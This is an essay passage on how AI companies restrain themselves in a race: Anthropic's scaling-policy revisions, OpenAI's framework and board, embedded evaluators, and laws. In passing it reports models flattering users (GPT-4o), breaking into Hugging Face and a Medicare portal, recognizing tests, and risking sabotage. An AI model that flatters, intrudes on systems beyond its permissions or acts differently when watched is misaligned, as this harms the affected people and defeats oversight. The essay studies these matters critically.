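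The profit motive alone explains some of the haste. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o after tests with users looked good, even though some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off. The new version flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days and admitted it had made the wrong decision. The profit motive can also favor caution. A company whose agents break into other people's systems may face lawsuits, lose customers and attract regulators, so a firm that cared only about profit might also have paused after the Hugging Face incident.

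Competition is the explanation that best fits the timing. OpenAI slowed down in August and September, which meant Anthropic would lose less ground by slowing down in November. On the day Anthropic announced its delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Companies in an assurance game would move together like this, each becoming more willing to hold back as the other did. But both companies might instead have been reacting to the same alarming behavior they saw in their models that summer, rather than to each other.

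Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier been reluctant to rely on decisions by a single firm. In June, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments must set the rules, "not private companies acting alone". By the end of November, each had delayed training without waiting for a law or an agreement. Competition evidently left them more room to delay than the strongest version of the race argument implies, though none of the delays lasted long enough to show how much.

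The public record also favors the companies, because they announce the delays they make but rarely the ones they considered and rejected. The number of announced pauses is therefore a poor measure of how often companies choose caution over speed. The record is also biased against the companies, because accidents and resignations attract more attention than an ordinary week in which staff followed the rules.

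Anthropic's decision in January should be more informative. If its safety work is behind schedule while OpenAI is training at full speed, extending the delay would put Anthropic at a disadvantage, and competition could not easily explain that choice. Resuming training on time would be harder to interpret, because the safety work might be finished.

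## Which safeguards can an organization build into itself?

A company can restrain its own use of the mission-based justification by settling some questions before it comes under competitive pressure. It usually does this with a precommitment, a rule that binds it to stop or slow down when a stated condition is met. Without one, when a rival is about to launch and the company has the most to lose by stopping, managers must decide whether the protection lost by slowing down outweighs the harm a hazard may do (premise 4 of the argument).

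### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-documented precommitment in AI is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels, sets of precautions that grow stricter as models become more dangerous. It promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its models reached a level before the required precautions were in place, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

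In this version, Anthropic also addressed the replacement argument by saying it would not treat a dangerous model as acceptable just because other companies' models were dangerous too. It would consider loosening its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would consult governments and explain its decision publicly as far as it could.

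Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) restated the promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the exception had grown. The 2023 exception required an imminent catastrophe. The 2024 policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate.

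The table lists every revision up to version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026.

| Version | Main change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests at least every six months instead of every three | Frequent deadlines crowded out better tests |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests before building models at the current level | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
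| 2.2, May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and theft was not the main danger |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No more promise to pause whatever rivals do; new public safety goals and Risk Reports | One company cannot control the whole industry's risk |
| 3.1, April 2026 | A statement that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it | Readers had found the wording unclear |
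| 3.2, April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | None in the changelog |
| 3.3, May 2026 | A new threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | A closer match to the threat |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Complete Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff | The company had grown, and some details were very sensitive |

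The promise had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic (2026) says it led the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. As late as May 2025, Anthropic planned to withdraw or delete a model if it could not protect the model properly, although the chief executive could approve quicker substitutes that gave the same assurance.

The timing of some changes is less reassuring. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its level 3 security standard eight days before it released its first model under that standard. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work, but that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Crossing it would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the danger of models pursuing goals of their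 own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a much higher one. Anthropic did keep studying the problem, and published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic gave several reasons for the February rewrite. It had expected its thresholds to make clear to everyone when AI had become dangerous, but the test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high either. By the time researchers finished a long laboratory trial, more powerful models were available. Some precautions also looked impossible for one company to take alone. The research institute RAND had concluded that nobody could yet achieve its highest level of security for AI models, and that doing so would probably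 require help from national security agencies.

A strict rule can also distort the evidence that triggers it. Williams and Freund explain that under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to take very burdensome precautions or pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, cited this problem as one reason to change the policy.

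The two researchers at first disliked the new policy, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They came to prefer it to the alternatives of pausing and falling behind, or keeping the promise and then using the exception. They still worry that other companies will weaken their own rules without adding anything in return. They also write that Anthropic let people believe the promise was firmer than it was, and that it will largely be "grading its own homework" on the new goals.

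I find their case for honesty convincing, but it assumes that Anthropic would not have kept its promise. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely. A precommitment is useful only if outsiders expect the company to keep it when doing so is difficult. By withdrawing this one before keeping it became difficult, Anthropic gave them less reason to trust its next promise. Nine months later the company still showed restraint by delaying a large training run without any rule requiring it, but it can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes.

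### What the policy now requires in a race

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delaying a "highly capable" model in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must wait until it has made a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must wait until it matches their precautions. Neither commitment covers a close race with even one careless rival, which is the situation where people most often use the replacement argument. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

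Anthropic's current policy makes the replacement argument harder to use without scrutiny. If the danger from rivals' models plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. The report must compare Anthropic's precautions with its competitors', set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company did to encourage regulation.

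It is also hard to tell when a model is "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and seems likely to accelerate further. METR's October estimate was that Anthropic was progressing 1.9 times as fast as before. That estimate may use a different baseline from the policy's, but it is close enough to a doubling that reasonable people could disagree about whether the company has reached the threshold.

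### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's rules

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. William Saunders, who worked on AI safety at the company for three years, writes in an essay that the first draft did not say whether OpenAI would release a model it had rated "Critical", the level at which a system could endanger humanity. He says a senior executive asked whether staff couldn't imagine a situation in which they would want to release one. Saunders and several others objected, and OpenAI promised not to release models rated High or Critical unless it could reduce the risk.

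In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, and The Decoder noted that the revision followed reports of much shorter safety reviews at the company.

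OpenAI's conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 exception, but they could still fail gradually. If each company lowered its safeguards to slightly above those of the least careful one, the industry would end up close to its lowest standard. No single step would add much risk, just as losing one bean made little difference to Glover's villagers.

In August 2026, OpenAI cited the framework as a reason to slow the training of a model that might have Critical hacking ability. This is the best example so far of an AI company applying a precommitment when it was expensive, although OpenAI did so only after another model had broken into Hugging Face.

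In a 2025 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. All three companies have therefore kept the option of doing less if a rival does less.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also written separate documents to satisfy new laws. When OpenAI published its document in May, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In criticisms listed by Mowshowitz, Nathan Calvin objected that Anthropic's document has no binding rules on models the company uses internally.

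### A promise to help a rival

OpenAI made a more radical precommitment when it promised in its Charter to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI and to assist it instead. If the leading rival is careful, the replacement argument no longer gives OpenAI a reason to build, and the promise would oblige it to stop competing.

Saunders writes that the clause seemed mostly unrealistic. No outside judge decides which rivals qualify, so OpenAI can avoid the promise without breaking it by concluding that no rival is safe enough. A believer in the mission may reach that conclusion sincerely, because people who think their own company is unusually responsible tend to find faults in its rivals.

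The clause came closest to being tested in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then reportedly approached Amodei about running the company and merging it with Anthropic, and he declined. This was not a use of the clause, because the directors needed a chief executive and nobody claimed that Anthropic was about to build AGI. A stronger clause would let an outside panel decide when a rival qualified and would specify what OpenAI had to hand over, such as a fixed share of its computing power.

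### Who can overrule the founders?

A rule is weak if the people it restrains also interpret it. Giving others control adds a second opinion on whether the project still makes humanity safer (premise 2 of the argument).

OpenAI formally had such a check in its nonprofit board, which controlled the business and owed its duty to the mission instead of to investors. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. In their letter, they complained that the directors had said letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Altman returned within five days, and only one of the four directors stayed on the board.

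Those directors may have been right about their duty, since a nonprofit that exists to protect humanity should be willing to lose its company. But many employees held shares and were about to get a chance to sell some at a high price. The episode shows that the legal power to dismiss a founder achieves little when the staff and the main investor can rebuild the company elsewhere. A law firm later concluded that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal, so the episode can't show whether a board would also lose a fight over a dangerous model. Saunders came to doubt both the old board's ability to govern and the good faith of OpenAI's leaders.

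In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a structure in which its nonprofit would give up control. It abandoned that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the arrangement it completed that October, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned about 26% of the business and could appoint and remove its directors. The foundation's safety committee could stop a release. But nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the foundation's check on the company depended mainly on the directors keeping their promise to think differently in one of their two roles.

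Anthropic separates these roles more clearly. In its prospectus, it describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust elects a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and on the remaining directors, no matter how few ordinary shares the founders own. At SpaceX, by contrast, Musk's shares let him elect most of the board.

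The trust's independence is limited because, as Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus, Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule it. They could apparently do so by voting, without having to threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff and a founder did to defeat the board in 2023. Employees who care about safety might use that power to stop the trust if it became reckless, but they might also use it to protect their shares.

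Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Anthropic has announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. He knows how institutions fail, but he would probably depend on others to tell him whether a model was hiding its goals. The right to order an outside review, which the trust gained in April 2026, may therefore matter more than any one appointment.

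Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, ordinarily decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and then inform the board and the trust. The independent technical authority that the Columbia investigators designed for NASA would have given such decisions to engineers with no responsibility for the schedule.

### Rules for people who think they are in a race

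Saunders resigned from OpenAI and wrote eight principles for people building AGI, partly by imagining what he would have done at Los Alamos. He defines a company as racing when it thinks the world will be better off if it wins, and for that reason does something that would otherwise be bad for other people.

Two of the principles cover any decision that could lead to disaster. The first is to seek the broadest legitimate authority possible, and at least to involve people without a conflict of interest. Saunders would not leave such a decision to people with vast wealth or power at stake. He also distrusts the judgment of those who have spent years making a system safe, because it is hard to do that work while thinking critically about the system's dangers.

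The second principle puts the burden of proof on whoever imposes the risk. A company should have overwhelming evidence of net benefit, count the harms to outsiders as rigorously as the benefits, and have independent people check the result. Saunders suggests that benefits 1.1 times the harms are not enough and that ten times might be, if the company is confident that its estimates are not off by a factor of ten. In the earlier model, a newcomer cuts the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points. A tenfold margin would allow it to add only 0.3 points by speeding up the field, and few companies could show that they add so little.

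He also ranks the kinds of evidence a company might offer, from mathematical proof, which he thinks is impossible for AI, down to a general feeling that the system is probably fine. Fixing one dangerous behavior without understanding its cause ranks low because nobody then knows how many similar problems remain.

Most of the other principles test whether the race is real and worth running. A company should write down in advance what would make it stop, keep accurate information about its rivals, compare the harm of losing with the harm of racing, and seriously try alternatives such as negotiation. It should not give power to unaccountable people. Saunders suggests that if the company stopped, its staff could work on products and on making existing models more reliable.

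An organization can adopt written stopping conditions that state what evidence would disprove premise 3, the claim that caution reduces protection. The Manhattan Project could have agreed in 1942 to reconsider its work if intelligence officers found that Germany had no large plants for making bomb material. Weizsäcker's papers would then have forced a discussion in late 1944. An AI company could commit to slowing down if its lead over its nearest careless rival exceeded, say, six months, and have outsiders measure that lead twice a year.

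Anthropic's policy has a similar safeguard, a promise to delay when the company is clearly ahead. But the promise applies only if the company has clear evidence of its lead, and it admits that it will often lack enough information to tell, so the default under uncertainty is to continue. Saunders would make stopping the default, because he fears an irreversible mistake more than a missed opportunity. Someone who thinks a reckless rival is certain to build the same thing will reject that, because waiting could then be an irreversible mistake too.

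### Imagining the failure first

A premortem is a quick way to look for flaws in a plan. Before starting a project, team members imagine that it has already failed, and each writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularized the method in 2007, wanted to make it safe for people with doubts to speak up. Thiokol's engineers had to contradict their managers to object to a launch, whereas in a premortem finding objections is everyone's job.

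The evidence for premortems is modest. In a 1989 experiment, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave more explanations for an outcome when they took it as certain. Klein cited the experiment as showing that premortems help people identify the causes of future events, but the additional explanations weren't necessarily right. In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked people to evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic, and a premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons did. Lower confidence would help an overconfident team, but neither study showed that premortems lead to better decisions.

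In a premortem, a company with a civilizational mission would benefit most from imagining that its pursuit of the mission caused the harm. Staff could suppose that it is 2030, the feared rival turned out to be years behind, and their own haste caused the catastrophe. This would test premise 2, which an ordinary premortem about a late product or an angry customer would not.

### Letting employees object

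Employees are often the first to know that a risk is larger than their leaders admit, so protecting employees who object makes it harder for leaders to defend premise 4 by leaving out facts.

For years, according to Saunders, OpenAI gave departing employees agreements that threatened them with the loss of shares worth millions of dollars if they criticized the company, and it kept the agreements secret from current staff. A member of its Safety Advisory Group who opposed a release could have lost the job and then been pressured to sign away the right to tell the public or the government about their concerns. OpenAI backed down in 2024, after journalists revealed the terms and staff protested.

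That June, Saunders and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They wanted companies to stop applying such agreements to criticism about risk, provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. The last request is the most contentious, because a public warning may reveal trade secrets or security flaws. The signatories accepted that employees should protect such information, but argued that employees had to be free to go public until an adequate anonymous process existed.

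Anthropic now promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from publicly raising safety concerns. Staff can anonymously report violations of its scaling policy, and more than one person can receive the reports, including a board member if the complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board gets a summary every quarter. There is some evidence that people can speak freely, since Hubinger said publicly, while still working there, that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

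The reporting system covers violations of the policy, though, so loosening the policy reduces what employees can report. In 2025, an employee could have reported that Anthropic was training a model without the required precautions. If the company did the same today because a careless rival was close behind, and the board and the trust approved it, there might be no violation to report. An employee could still object in public, but couldn't say that Anthropic had broken a commitment. Whistleblower protection laws have an advantage here because an employer can't rewrite them.

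### When the rule itself is wrong

All these safeguards depend on people who may share the belief that makes the safeguards necessary. Anthropic's board can change the scaling policy after consulting the trust, and OpenAI's chief executive could overrule the Safety Advisory Group when Saunders worked there. Directors could weaken a safeguard in good faith. If they think humanity's survival depends on their company staying ahead, they will see a rule that holds it back as a mistake and feel a duty to correct it.

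Leaders who want to change a safety commitment will sometimes be right. Anthropic wrote its first policy when its models were essentially chatbots, and said then that it was "building the airplane while flying it". Its three-month testing deadline led to hurried tests, and a promise to meet an impossible security standard would have protected nobody unless the company had actually stopped development. A company that refused to revise its first guesses might spend its effort on the wrong dangers, and would also learn to promise very little.

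A company should be able to correct its rules without being able to escape them. Anthropic records every change and its board must approve it, but the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. It could instead let stricter rules take effect at once and delay looser ones by six months. The pause promise would then have stayed in force until late August despite the February 2026 rewrite, long enough to cover the launch of Fable 5 in June. The delay would prolong any real harm the old rule was doing, and six months is a long time in AI. But a company could usually explain an honest mistake to its trustees and wait to correct it, and the delay would prevent it from making an exception for its next model. The board could also abolish the waiting period, but only after the same six-month delay.

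## Which safeguards have to come from outside?

A company can loosen any rule it wrote for itself, and its rules do not bind its rivals. A law can fix both problems. If it makes every developer wait before using a new model, companies can no longer make the replacement argument that waiting would let a less careful rival get ahead, at least about rivals under the same law. Outsiders can also call a project too dangerous without admitting that they spent years on a mistake.

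But government officials can believe in a mission as strongly as any founder, as the history of nuclear power shows.

### A regulator that promoted what it regulated

In 1954, Congress told the US Atomic Energy Commission to encourage private companies to build nuclear power plants and to make sure the plants were safe. Any safety rule that delayed a plant therefore held back the commission's own program.

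A 1957 study for the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the worst reactor accident might kill 3,400 people. In the mid-1960s, an update for larger reactors raised the figure to as many as 45,000, but the commission did not release it until 1973, after critics threatened legal action. Tests in Idaho had meanwhile cast doubt on the emergency system for cooling an overheating reactor, because most of the water never reached the core in a small mock-up. At the hearings that followed, scientists from the commission's own laboratories testified that its rules were too weak.

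Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. It gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and moved research and promotion to another agency. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulator.

Later critics complained of the opposite fault, too much caution. A regulator takes the blame for accidents but not for the plants that nobody builds, even if people burn coal instead and die from the smoke. In 2024, Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. Separating regulation from promotion can therefore replace a bias toward building with a bias against it. If AI companies are right that their technology could end humanity, the bias against building is the less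 dangerous of the two.

### Making viruses more dangerous to prevent a pandemic

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered bird flu viruses to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The researchers argued that knowing which mutations to watch for would help the world prepare for a pandemic. Critics feared that an altered virus would escape and start one.

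In 2014, the public health researchers Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby used records of past laboratory accidents to estimate that a year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier, taking his own laboratory's precautions into account, estimated less than once in 33 billion years. Even the lower end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is more than three million times as high. Fouchier knew his laboratory better than they did, but his figure barely allowed for the possibility that his own reasoning was wrong.

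In October 2014, the US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause halted 21 projects, though officials later let 10 of them resume. It ended in December 2017, when the health department began sending such proposals to a review panel. The panel reviewed only a few in its first five years, partly because the agency that funded the research decided which proposals to send.

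A broader policy was due to take effect in May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered the White House science office to replace it within 120 days and suspended federal funding for the most dangerous experiments in the meantime. The office missed its deadline, so the suspension was still in place at the start of 2026 and laboratories had no new policy.

The 2014 pause took effect quickly because the government funded the research. AI companies get their money from investors and customers, so officials can't slow them down by withholding grants.

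### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers have often seen an AI model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Models may also recognize they are being tested, and much of the danger depends on how well a company monitors its models. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator and so stands to gain from this argument, but the Hugging Face incident supports it.

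Embedded evaluators are supposed to provide an outside check. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says they can follow training as it happens, see how managers make decisions and talk to employees. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a team from METR this kind of access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. But it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its October assessment.

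The comparison with banks is too generous, because bank supervisors work for agencies that can punish a bank, and the bank can't make them leave. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to recuse itself.

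Money is another source of dependence. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially, but it acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund them. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, helps businesses adopt AI and so has a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it can matter who pays an auditor. Factories there hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories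 then polluted less.

A draft AI bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress applied little of this lesson. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), it would have let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. But even with a fixed fee, an evaluator who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could remove that reason by choosing the evaluators and paying them from a levy on the whole industry.

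### Laws, bills and a promise

Embedded evaluators work inside Anthropic because the company invited them. The table compares the main measures that bind or would bind companies, along with the voluntary accord that President Trump favors.

| Measure | What it asks of companies | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
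| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act's rules for the most capable general models | Assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
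| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Four layers of controls and audits | None | Signed in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent audits, incident reports, risk assessments | Binding if passed | A bill in the House |
| Amodei's five principles | Testing, evaluators, speed limits | Binding if Congress adopts them | An outline for a future law |

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and California's attorney general can act against those that don't. But each company writes its own framework and can weaken it, provided it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The definition of such an incident is narrow: loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury,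 so OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal might not have qualified.

The whistleblower protection is similarly limited, covering employees whose job is to assess or manage serious risks but giving less help to an engineer who discovers a danger by accident. The state also cannot use SB 53 to block a model. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, with annual revenue of just over $500 million, the largest fine for a single violation is only 0.2% of that revenue. The European Commission can impose much larger fines and make a company restrict or withdraw a model.

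The White House Accord has no penalties. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, agreeing that developers should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside evaluator and an independent committee of the board. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that Trump called the accord morally binding and said companies should police themselves. A board committee would have little independence from Musk at SpaceX, xAI's parent company, because his shares let him elect most of the board.

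The signatories and the White House already disagree about how much the accord achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu also writes that Trump increasingly sees American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. If so, the president has a conflict much like the old Atomic Energy Commission's.

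### A speed limit

Amodei's November outline would give the government far more power. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", since a single company that acted differently from the rest could endanger the public. Under the plan, as described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use. Every frontier AI company would have to host embedded evaluators.

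The other two principles concern speed. One would moderate how fast AI advances across the industry. The other would prevent full recursive self-improvement, perhaps by making companies wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would also give evaluators time to check whether the new model could be trusted with that work.

The wait would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid it by improving in small steps. Ten improvements of 5% each compound to about 63%, though none looks significant on its own. NASA accepted growing damage to the shuttle's O-rings in much the same way, by comparing each flight with the last. Regulators could prevent this by comparing every new model with the last one that had completed a full wait.

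Congress is not close to passing such a law. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Democrats will control both chambers from January and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects Trump to veto any regulation.

### When companies help write the rules

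Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains enough influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that critics accuse Amodei of seeking it and that his proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The usual fear is that a large company will support rules that only large companies can afford. Lawmakers can reduce this danger by exempting small developers. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on large developers, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would also vary its requirements by size.

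Companies can also try to weaken the rules that apply to them. Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would have let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court. The bill required the court to consider the harm that blocking the model might do, but not the harm of allowing it. The bill would also have let evaluators certify themselves and would have overridden frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois.

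Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that lawmakers had asked to see the company's older proposals as a bill, and that some newer ideas were not ready to be drafted as law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that circulating the draft showed Anthropic would accept a weak law. The company promised revisions. Six weeks later, Amodei called for licensed evaluators and wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

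The November outline is much stronger than the draft, which counts against the claim that Anthropic wants only to protect itself. But critics could object to the draft only because somebody leaked it. Lawmakers need the companies' technical knowledge, and they could reduce the risk of capture by publishing every draft a company sends them.

Industry pressure can also weaken rules the government writes. In May 2026, the White House had a draft order for a 90-day review of powerful models before release. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, Trump put off signing after objections from Sacks and others in the industry, and the final order allowed 30 days.

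### Damage that nobody could pay for

Courts can make a company pay for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. Amodei wants this liability to continue alongside regulation. He adds, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

The threat of a lawsuit deters a company best when the company could afford to pay the damages. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it's worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. It would save money by refusing a $20 billion precaution that removed the risk, even though the precaution would prevent $100 billion of expected damage. If the disaster were human extinction, the company would face no lawsuit at all, because nobody would be left to sue.

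Insurers might make companies more careful by inspecting them and charging the careless ones more. But insurers base prices on past losses, and they rely on most customers not having an accident at the same time. A flaw in one popular AI model could hurt thousands of businesses on the same day. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

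Nuclear power had the same problem. In the 1950s, private insurers would insure a reactor for only about $60 million. Congress added $500 million of government money in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and capped liability at the total, about $560 million. The study that put deaths at 3,400 had estimated property damage of up to $7 billion, so victims might have recovered only 8% of their losses. Since 1975, American reactor operators have also had to help pay for one another's worst accidents. A similar rule would give AI companies a financial reason to object to a reckless rival, but it would leave the largest losses uncovered.

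The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed charging companies for near misses, while they can still pay. If an incident did $10 million of damage but had a 1-in-10,000 chance of becoming a $10 trillion catastrophe, a court could add $1 billion in punitive damages. Jurors would struggle to estimate that chance, because they would have no better evidence for it than the companies do.

### Agreeing to slow down

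Companies may break the law if they agree to slow down together. A company can delay a model on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. But the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and when competitors agree to produce less, American courts usually rule the deal illegal without asking whether they had a good reason. A pact to delay new models could look like such a deal. The government could prosecute the companies, and customers could sue for three times their losses.

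A concern for safety is a weak defense to an antitrust charge. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, holding that Congress had chosen competition and that engineers who wanted an exception should ask Congress for one. Judges have reason to be suspicious, because companies can agree to hold back improvements that the public would want. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

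Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Congress could exempt a particular agreement from antitrust law, as it has for some emergencies. In 2020, the government used the Defense Production Act to let competing medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. A law that limited the pace of development equally for every company would be simpler, since the companies would not have to agree on anything. In the meantime, they can share safety research and develop common tests with much less legal risk.

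### Rules that stop at the border

An American law would not bind developers in China, so the replacement argument would still apply to them. According to Stanton, Amodei's answer is to slow China down too. He wants strong export controls on chips and the equipment for making them and an end to Chinese access to foreign data centers over the internet. He also wants tighter security against theft and action against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers.

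The fear of losing to China is a poor argument against most of the measures in the table, because reporting an incident or hosting evaluators takes hardly any research time. It is a much stronger argument against limits on the pace of development, because the United States may lead by only several months, and a long slowdown would require China to slow down as well.

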